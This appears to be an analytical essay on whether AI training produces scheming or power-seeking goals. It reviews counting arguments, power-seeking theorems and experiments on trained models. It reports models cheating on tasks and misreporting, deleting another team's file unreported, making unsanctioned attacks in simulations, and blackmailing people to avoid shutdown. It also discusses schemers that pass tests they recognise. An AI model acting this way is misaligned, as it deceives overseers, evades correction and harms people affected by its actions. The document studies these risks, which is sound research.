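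- **1/4:** Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side when the point lies in a smaller central circle with half the radius, which covers a quarter of the area.

All three calculations are correct, but each treats something different as equally likely. The problem has a single answer only if we specify how to draw the chord. Assigning probabilities to goals raises the same difficulty. If we divide goals into harmless and harmful ones and treat the two groups as equally likely, the chance of a harmful goal is 50%. If we list one harmless goal and 999 harmful ones and treat each goal as equally likely, it is 99.9%. We can't use the principle of indifference to choose between these two ways of dividing goals.

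The AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think the principle is false. They argue that it seems right for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. Even with dice, it fails if we apply it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

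The best-known target of this criticism is an argument about scheming, which means performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates about a 25% chance that an AI would be scheming if developers trained it with ordinary methods on long and varied real-world tasks. His estimate is for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals and understands its own situation.

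Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as getting coins, getting reward, or something that nearly always goes along with them. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, because collecting coins now may help it gain power later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

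The strict argument relies on orthogonality for the claim that an AI could have many different goals, and on a form of instrumental convergence for the claim that many of those goals would give it a reason to behave well in training. It doesn't cover every way an AI could turn out badly, since an AI can have bad goals without scheming.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict argument himself, because it seems to assume that training is equally likely to produce each of the models it counts. He repeats an example of Garfinkel's: almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but it doesn't follow that cars are hard to build. He also imagines 2<sup>100</sup> goals that would lead to scheming for every goal that wouldn't. If each step of training can halve the range of goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

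This example shows that selection can easily outweigh numbers, but the selection has to work against schemers in particular. A schemer that behaves perfectly in training gets as much reward as an honest AI. Carlsmith hopes schemers will do slightly worse because they spend some effort working out when to behave and when to rebel.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to become a schemer and still do well in training, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training will avoid it. The number of goals still matters. Carlsmith wouldn't take nearly as seriously the possibility that an AI would play along in training because it wanted the lab's staff to get raises, since that requires one very odd goal. He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled.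 It can't produce a figure such as his 25%, which reflects his judgment about many other considerations.

### Why the same count predicts that networks can't add

Belrose and Pope object that a parallel argument would show that neural networks can't generalize. A network that overfits does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to get new cases right, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce overfitting.

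They illustrate this with an experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000<sup>2</sup>, or 100 million, possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>, functions that assign an answer to every pair. They trained the network on 992 examples, and about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> of these functions give the right answer to all 992.

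A function picked at random from this set has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right, so it will solve about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million or so. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions that solve more than half was too small for standard software to calculate. A rough estimate of that share is one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup>. Yet trained networks learn to solve addition problems they haven't seen.

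Counting functions also gives the wrong prediction about network size. Wider networks usually do better than narrow ones on new cases, and with suitable settings they never do worse. From the count, we might expect larger networks to overfit more, because they can represent more functions, most of which are bad at new cases.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to overfit badly, so that they were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. The parameters of these networks, the numbers that determine how a network behaves, were usually quite close to those that ordinary training finds. Yet ordinary training produced a network that was right about 98.5% of new cases. Badly overfit networks are therefore possible but very unlikely to result from ordinary training, and someone who only counted possibilities would predict the wrong result.

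In his reply, Carlsmith defends the hazy argument with a story about a man called Bob, who ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it seems quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he recently played golf, although the town has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our guess about the restaurant much. Similarly, it may have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tried training large networks, and the fact that they didn't overfit may tell us little about scheming.

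Overfitting and scheming both depend on which solution training selects when many solutions fit the data. Counting possible solutions gave a badly wrong prediction about overfitting, which researchers could check. That is a good reason to trust counting less as a way to predict scheming, which they can't check.

Carlsmith also asks what people who reject the principle of indifference would say about a murder in a town of 1,000 people. Without other evidence, it seems sensible to give each person a probability of about 1 in 1,000 of being the murderer. This works because we already agree that people are the right things to count, but there is no equally obvious way to divide goals.

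Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't make it that unlikely. They do mention some evidence about training, such as networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. But language models already respond very differently to sentences that differ by one word, so this tendency can't rule out much. Belrose and Pope also suggest that networks would find it hard to carry out the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. This is less reassuring now that AIs routinely write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

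### Whether goals are basic enough to count

Belrose and Pope have a second argument for anyone who wants to keep some version of the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. For example, if a machine sets the width of the cubes it makes, we should treat all widths as equally likely and work out the probabilities of different volumes from that.

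On Huemer's view, someone could count an AI's possible goals if its goal explained its behavior. A goal might explain the behavior of an AI with a "goal slot", a part that could hold any goal while the rest of the system worked out how to achieve it. Belrose and Pope reject the view that goals are fundamental in this way, which they call "goal realism". They think a trained AI has many habits that different situations trigger, and that its "goal" is just our summary of how it behaves. They also cite Millidge's argument that keeping goals fully separate from abilities is inefficient.

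Even an AI that contains an explicit objective may pursue it only within a narrow task. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a second program picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the model proposed vastly more plans, the system still wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital into canceling all surgery. It would probably choose a plan that the second program wrongly rated as low-risk, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. This would be bad for the patient, but it wouldn't involve trying to take over the world.

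Belrose and Pope also discuss a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection couldn't have made the frog aim at flies rather than small black dots, because in the frog's environment snapping at either catches the same number of flies. They think there is no further fact about which the frog is really aiming at. Evolution only had to produce a frog that did the right thing in the situations it was likely to encounter.

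A frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things can feed itself in its pond but could starve in a tank full of drifting black pellets, whether or not we say it has a goal. A superintelligence could also face situations very unlike its training, and we would want to know what it would do in them. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that we don't yet know which learned patterns will matter most in new situations. If they are right about goals, we still have to estimate how likely each pattern of behavior is, which is no easier than estimating how likely each goal is.

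Some behavior is also hard to explain without goals. Carlsmith points out that he might buy a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows a flight would get him there. If an AI reasons about its plans in the same way, its goals will explain what it does. Belrose later said that she and Pope hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

### Counting networks instead of functions

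Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had read a draft of the essay, argues more specifically that the error lies in counting functions. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many different parameter settings produce the same function. Some functions have vastly more settings than others, so counting functions is a poor guide to which one training will find.

Turner concludes that the usual counting arguments provide almost no evidence that ordinary training of language models will lead to scheming. He thinks anyone defending the argument must estimate how much of the space of parameter settings leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. He has also described his own earlier theorems about most reward functions as irrelevant counting arguments. He doesn't claim that alignment is easy, and he still worries about people deliberately turning AIs into agents and giving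 them large projects.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agrees that counting functions doesn't work. He says we should count the ways of implementing each function, and that his own arguments for scheming always did this. Suppose a program has 100 bits of memory, and the correct rule for some task takes up 20 of them. The other 80 bits can be anything, so 2<sup>80</sup> programs follow the rule. A program that memorizes the training examples might need 60 bits to store them, and the other 40 would determine its answers to new problems, so there are only 2<sup>40</sup> such programs. They may compute 2<sup>40</sup> different functions, but a random program is about a trillion times as likely to follow the correct rule as to memorize.

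Counting in this way correctly predicts that networks can generalize, so the addition example doesn't refute it. But Hubinger admits that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do the count effectively. Turner therefore doesn't see how Hubinger's arguments could have been about parameters, and he is right to be skeptical of the count's supposed results.

Researchers have begun to measure the volume of parameter space that different networks occupy. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that a network with randomly chosen parameters would behave almost exactly like a given trained one. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance was about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. They found that networks that had overfit occupied smaller volumes than those that generalized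 well. This fits the idea that training finds good solutions largely because they take up more space. However, Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of this idea, which holds that the chance of training producing a given network depends only on how well it fits the data and how common it was before training.

The amount of data may matter too. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared ordinary training with a random choice among all the parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly. It used small image classifiers whose parameters could each take only two values. Ordinary training's advantage on new images generally shrank as the number of training images rose from 30 to 600. So with enough data, volume may be a fairly good guide to what training finds, at least in small networks like these.

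Both papers support Turner and Hubinger's view that counting functions was a mistake, but they measure how networks perform on images and text. Applying the same method to scheming would require comparing the volume of networks that behave well in training because they are honest with the volume of those that behave well because they are scheming, and neither paper does this.

### Measures that leave out human values

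The choice of measure may hardly matter. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that on every measure that seems reasonable, an AI will care about something other than human values. A similar argument is that human values are so specific that they get very little weight unless we deliberately build information about them into the measure.

An obvious objection is that this is another counting argument, with measures in place of goals. There are infinitely many possible measures, so we would need a measure over measures to say that almost all of them give human values little weight. The same reasoning would also support false conclusions. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet most intelligent land animals have legs because evolution favored them.

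If many quite different measures agree, that is some evidence, but only if training resembles at least one of them. Goertzel's point that a mind taught by humans isn't random applies here too. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares people who ignore this to creationists who calculate how unlikely it is that a protein would form by chance. Evolution makes new proteins by modifying old ones. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar. AI developers likewise start from human data and existing models.

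Gyges also accuses MIRI of relying on a counting argument and retreating to the possibility claim when challenged. That is partly unfair, because MIRI also argues that many motives can produce the same behavior in training. But that argument also requires some way of weighting the motives.

### A goal that takes 20 more bits

One popular measure gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. If the shortest program that specifies a goal is *K* bits long, the goal gets a weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so each extra bit halves its weight. *K* is called the goal's Kolmogorov complexity.

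Suppose a benign goal takes 20 more bits to specify than some harmful goal. Before training, the odds against the benign goal are 2<sup>20</sup> to 1, or about a million to one. Evidence from training can offset these odds. Suppose an AI with the benign goal always does what its developers want in certain tests, while one with the harmful goal does so only half the time. Each time the AI passes a test, the odds in favor of the benign goal double. After it passes *m* tests, they are 2<sup>*m* − 20</sup> to 1. The two goals are equally likely after 20 tests, and the benign goal is about 1,000 times as likely after 30.

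Even if the two goals lead to different behavior in only one training situation in 10,000, the odds will be even after about 200,000 situations. But if the goals lead to the same behavior in *every* training situation, the odds will still be a million to one after a billion of them. This might be the case for a schemer, because it would do what its developers wanted in training whatever its long-term goal was.

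Steven Byrnes makes this point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. He also thinks that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A list of every goal in the dictionary, starting with "aardvark" and "abacus", is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, an instruction reading "The goal is" is shorter than one reading "The goal is helpfulness". If the AI fills the gap with whatever random bits come next, it will get a random goal. Byrnes assumes that the AI can already scheme. He agrees that a random network couldn't, and that scheming takes more computation than honesty.

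The 20-bit figure is only an illustration, and the real difference could be much larger or could favor the benign goal. The difference depends partly on the language used to describe the goals. In a programming language with a single short command for "whatever is good for people", a benign goal could be shorter than a harmful one. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but that amount could easily be more than 20 bits.

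An advanced AI will already have concepts such as honesty, so Carlsmith argues that training might only have to point to the concept of honesty to make it the AI's goal. If the AI has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, or about a quadrillion, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label. Pointing to honesty would then take at most about 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest harmful goal.

Carlsmith considers this a very small difference. If each bit takes up one parameter, 50 bits are one twenty-billionth of the capacity of an AI with a trillion parameters. By the 2<sup>−*K*</sup> rule, however, a 50-bit difference makes the simpler goal about a quadrillion times as likely. The first calculation matters if a simpler goal helps only by leaving more parameters free for other work, and the second if training selects goals in proportion to 2<sup>−*K*</sup>.

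Training may not follow the 2<sup>−*K*</sup> rule. Carlsmith points out that if training strongly favored the simplest goals, an AI trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because hydrogen is easy to specify, and he is skeptical of such predictions. Belrose says she would be shocked if the kind of simplicity that neural networks favor had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. If we instead defined simple goals as the ones that training tends to produce, we would need to know what training produces before we could tell which goals were simple.

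### Finding out what training selects

We could settle Bertrand's problem by watching someone draw a thousand chords. Researchers can similarly train many neural networks on tasks where two goals lead to the same behavior, then test the networks in situations where the goals lead to different behavior. The results would show how often training produced each goal, without anyone having to decide how many goals are possible.

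Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about what training favors would be more useful than a debate about the principle of indifference. If training turned out to work against schemers, he would be happy to focus less on counting arguments. But a capable schemer might recognize a test for scheming and pass it, so researchers would also need tests that it couldn't recognize, or some way to examine its reasoning.

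Developers can also change what training selects. Carlsmith suggests putting AIs under more time pressure, so that the extra reasoning involved in scheming would reduce their reward more. If this worked, scheming would become less likely even though the number of possible goals stayed the same.

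## What theorems about most reward functions show

Alex Turner, who thinks we can't predict scheming by counting goals, had earlier helped to produce the most rigorous account of which actions serve most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many simple environments, an ideal agent would avoid shutdown under most of the goals it could have. They didn't need a measure over all possible goals, because they compared each goal only with reshuffled versions of itself.

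### Shuffling the rewards

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds where an agent makes a series of choices. The world is always in one of a fixed set of states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, each arrangement of the player, the ghosts and the remaining dots is a state. How likely each next state is depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

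Suppose an agent chooses among shutdown and two other outcomes, A and B, and stays forever in whichever it picks. The three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments, so A or B is best in the other two thirds. Any three different numbers would give the same result. With 99 other outcomes, shutdown would be best in 1% of the assignments.

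The general theorem compares two regions of outcomes, such as everything an agent could reach by going left and everything it could reach by going right. Suppose the region on the right contains a relabeled copy of the one on the left, meaning that some of its states, once renamed, offer all the same possibilities as the left. The right may also offer others. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right better. Each reward function that favors the left has its own partner that favors the right, so the first kind can't outnumber the second. Therefore, when a reward function's rewards are reshuffled among the states, going right is optimal under at least half of the reshufflings that favor one side, and usually under more.

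In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, but one who stays alive can reach thousands of others. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore stay alive under most reshufflings of any reward function, even one unrelated to the game's score.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do on average if its rewards were random. If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, while one that can choose between two states can expect 2/3. Power in this sense isn't always worth seeking. In one of their examples, an option with a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and an option with a power of 2/3 is optimal for the rest. The more powerful option is usually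 a detour, like driving to a junction with roads to three towns when there is a shortcut to two of them.

No real AI finds the best possible policy in a complicated world, and Turner and colleagues later updated their paper to say that optimal policies can be very different from what real systems learn. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result beyond optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions. It requires the decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning roughly that a different goal can lead it to a different choice. Suppose the agent in the three-outcome case picks at random between its two best outcomes. It has a 50% chance of accepting shutdown in the four assignments that rank shutdown first or second, and no chance in the other two. On average, it still avoids shutdown two thirds of the time.

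The theorem's more serious limitation is that it counts every reshuffling equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some reshufflings may be more likely than others in practice, and they note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that developers could reverse the theorem's conclusion by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a relabeled copy of everything else the agent could do, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal under most reshufflings.

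In the three-outcome case, four dream states are enough to reverse the result. There are now six outcomes, and each gets the highest reward in one sixth of the assignments, so one of the four dreams is best in two thirds of them. Most assignments now favor a harmless retirement over avoiding shutdown, even though A and B haven't changed.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most AIs would choose Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated AI would see that the dreams are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply. But if four similar states shouldn't count as four, we can't conclude much from shutdown counting as one.

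The second reply is clearly better. An AI that wants paperclips won't find any in Dreamland, however many different dreams it could have there. A defender could add that the outcomes available to a running AI differ in ways that affect how well many goals are met, whereas the dreams don't. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what AIs will care about, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. As with the principle of indifference, the theorem's result depends on how we divide up the outcomes.

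### Other values an agent might have had

Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seizing control. An agent might stay switched on to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they describe this as an extrapolation from their results. Thorstad thinks the theorem is more useful as a reply to people who say we could just switch off an AI that was already trying to take over. It doesn't explain why an AI would try. Even an agent that wants power may not be willing to sacrifice everything else for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, since it may also care a little about the people who live in them.

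Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a reshuffled version of them. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a robber. He then adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. Most reshufflings would therefore make him commit a crime, but adding the extra options hasn't made him any more dangerous.

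Thorstad concedes that reshuffled values would matter if an AI could easily have ended up with them, for instance through slightly different training. But the model includes neither training nor learning, so we can't use it to judge how easily that could happen. He made a similar complaint in an earlier version of his argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). We want to know what will happen given designers' actual choices, and a theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment.

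In the three-outcome case, suppose training produces each of the two assignments that rank shutdown first with probability 49%, and each of the other four with probability 0.5%. Avoiding shutdown is still optimal in two thirds of the assignments, but an AI trained this way has only a 2% chance of avoiding it. Training could also raise that chance far above two thirds, for example by producing an AI that cares about finishing its tasks, which it can't do while switched off.

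Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that a superintelligence would need only modest moral learning to conclude that removing itself is better than disempowering humanity. Like Dung's professor of ethics, it might reach that conclusion without being motivated to act on it.

### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. He assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how much she would like it. The draw doesn't favor any outcome, high and low numbers are equally likely, and how much she likes one outcome doesn't depend on how much she likes another. He then asks which choices would probably be rational for her, given those desires.

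In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. For any set of desires that makes the first action better, there is an equally probable set, with her likes and dislikes swapped, that makes the second action better. So if Sia has to choose between shutdown and one fixed alternative, the chance that she prefers shutdown is 50%.

This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' results, because in the three-outcome case an agent that avoids shutdown can still choose between A and B. Gallow finds the same effect when Sia makes several choices in a row. Suppose someone offers her a different prize on each of ten days, and she can take only one. The first prize has a 10% chance of being her favorite, so there is a 90% chance that she will wait on the first day. In general, she is biased toward choices that leave her more options later.

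Gallow finds two other biases. One is toward actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results is usually middling by Sia's standards, because its good and bad possibilities partly cancel out. It is therefore less likely to be her best option than an action with only one possible result, which may be wonderful or terrible. If her desires follow a bell curve, the value of a fifty-fifty gamble varies only about 71% as much as that of a sure thing. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses the most predictable of three actions 38% of the time and the least predictable 29% of the time.

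The last bias is toward keeping her current desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and she could first change her desires so that she is certain to choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever she prefers. She is therefore comparing the better of two random values with a single random value, and the former is higher two thirds of the time. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational in choosing means to a goal doesn't require an agent to preserve that goal.

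Gallow doesn't find a general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement. If Sia made herself smarter, she might leave more to chance, since she can't predict what she would choose afterward. Getting rid of humans might leave her with fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing new decisions on her. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more choices, so with random desires she would probably play.

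The roulette game is somewhat contrived, since staying alive normally leaves an agent with more choices, not fewer. One reader objected that under the vast majority of random desires, Sia would want more control over the world and gather resources early to use later. Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident what random desires would favor in such a case, but he shows that the answer depends on the details of the decision. He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion will probably say neither 500,000,000 nor 456,034, though 500,000,000 is the more likely of the two.

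### When power is attractive to almost anyone

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that most goals favor power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he also considers an agent with random goals, but he assumes less about how they are drawn. He assumes that swapping the values of two outcomes doesn't change the probability of a set of goals, that no range of goals has probability zero, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

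Suppose one position allows an agent to do everything it could do in another, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the first position. If the first position expands the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is certain to choose it and would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

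Tarsney argues that survival is usually an advantage of this kind, because an agent that stays alive could always do nothing and get the same results as if it had died. Gallow would disagree, because in his model a world where Sia is alive and idle is different from a world where she is dead, and she might care about the difference. They disagree partly because Tarsney's agent cares only about a fixed list of outcomes, while Gallow's may care about anything, including how it reached an outcome.

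Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will do in all of them. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that likes every outcome except one does better in the first position, because it can avoid the bad outcome instead of facing it 1/6 of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, because it gets that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time. We can't predict which position an agent will choose unless we know how many of the outcomes it likes.

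This problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome is valuable to almost any agent, unless it is already satisfied or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney therefore thinks his results are more informative about a superintelligence that could realistically take over than about AIs in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky.

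An AI could also be averse to seeking power in itself, as in Carlsmith's proposal that AIs should refuse certain actions whatever the results. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power. But developers can try to make the aversion much more likely, and then we know something about the AI's goals. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random.

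### Random goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to supply the missing connection to training. They consider every reward function under which an agent's behavior in training would have been optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of these at random. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or keep running.

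Training constrains the rewards only of states that the agent visited. Rewards in unvisited states can be reshuffled without changing how well the agent did in training. If shutdown and all the alternatives to it are new to the agent, the three-outcome argument applies again. With *n* alternative states that the agent can return to repeatedly, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead it to avoid shutdown. That is two thirds for two alternatives and 99% for 99. The agent must care enough about the future for repeated visits to these states to be worth more than a single visit to the shutdown state.

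This is a claim about likelihood in trained agents, but it assumes that training picks at random among all the goals that fit. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions and hope that others will investigate how realistic it is. The assumption implies that nothing an agent learns about familiar situations affects what it wants in new ones. For example, repeatedly training an agent to let people switch it off would not make it any more likely to let them do so in an unfamiliar room.

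Krakovna and Kramar's own example suggests that training doesn't work this way. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned the wrong goal, but its rewards for the new levels still fit a simple pattern from the old ones. Nearly all the reshufflings that Krakovna and Kramar count would have sent it somewhere else.

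These theorems don't establish how likely a trained AI is to resist shutdown or seek power. Turner and colleagues count reshufflings, Gallow and Tarsney draw goals at random, and Krakovna and Kramar draw them at random from those that fit the training. A probability for real AIs would have to come from evidence about which goals training produces, and Gallow calls for empirical work on that question. The theorems do give developers a reason not to assume that an AI will accept shutdown merely because nobody trained it to resist. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with being switched off may well prefer some other option.

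## What trained models show about which goals training produces

In experiments, trained models' behavior in unfamiliar situations is related to what their developers wanted but doesn't always match it. If training picked at random among all the goals that fit its data, that behavior would have almost nothing to do with what developers wanted. These experiments measure behavior, so inferring a model's final goals from them requires further argument.

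### How much models differ

Recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a 9-gigabyte file another team was still using and didn't report it.

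Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these nine:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
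| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true order near the top could be different. But the gap between 4% and 63% is too large to be due to chance.

It is harder to tell whether capability explains the ranking. Newer models cheat less than older ones from the same company. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models are usually more capable, but their developers have also had more time to train them not to cheat, so either could explain the lower rates. The developer seems to matter a lot, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least.

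A newer model can also behave worse than older ones. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises with the filters that normally block attacks turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. These results don't conflict with Gray Swan's, which come from different tests and a different version of Astra, but they count against a simple rule that behavior improves with capability.

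How often a model cheats also depends on the task and the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, 21 of the 22 models cheated, for instance by looking up published solutions, and 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Stricter instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when told not to.

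The drop suggests that many of these models weren't determined to cheat, and did so partly because nobody had ruled it out. The remaining 8.5% is more worrying, because a misunderstanding is less likely to explain why a model broke an explicit rule. AISI also treats its cheating figures as lower bounds, since the automated monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some cases. Still, looking up an answer is far milder than the misalignment that Thorstad thinks a catastrophe would require.

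### Whether good behavior carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will face, so it has to apply what it learns to new ones. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of this behavior and for training that would prevent it.

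The researchers considered whether some part of Claude's training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main problem was safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did little to prepare Claude to act on its own with email and other tools. In those situations, they think, Claude fell back on what it had learned from human writing, which probably included science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

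Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, but the average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

Another set of examples worked equally well with 1/28 as much text, even though they were quite unlike the tests. In these examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma, such as how to settle a copyright dispute, and the AI gave advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, a document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no such training.

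Training directly on situations like the tests also failed to reduce misbehavior in broader audits. Anthropic had used this method for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

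In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits of similar training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are evidence against the view that a model's preferences come more or less at random from what Yudkowsky and Soares call a "default sea". If they did, training a model to give good advice about copyright wouldn't make it less likely to blackmail people. But the results also show that good examples don't reliably teach good motives. Thousands of examples of the right behavior had little effect until they came with the right reasons, and a model that still blackmails someone in 19% of runs is not what Anthropic intended.

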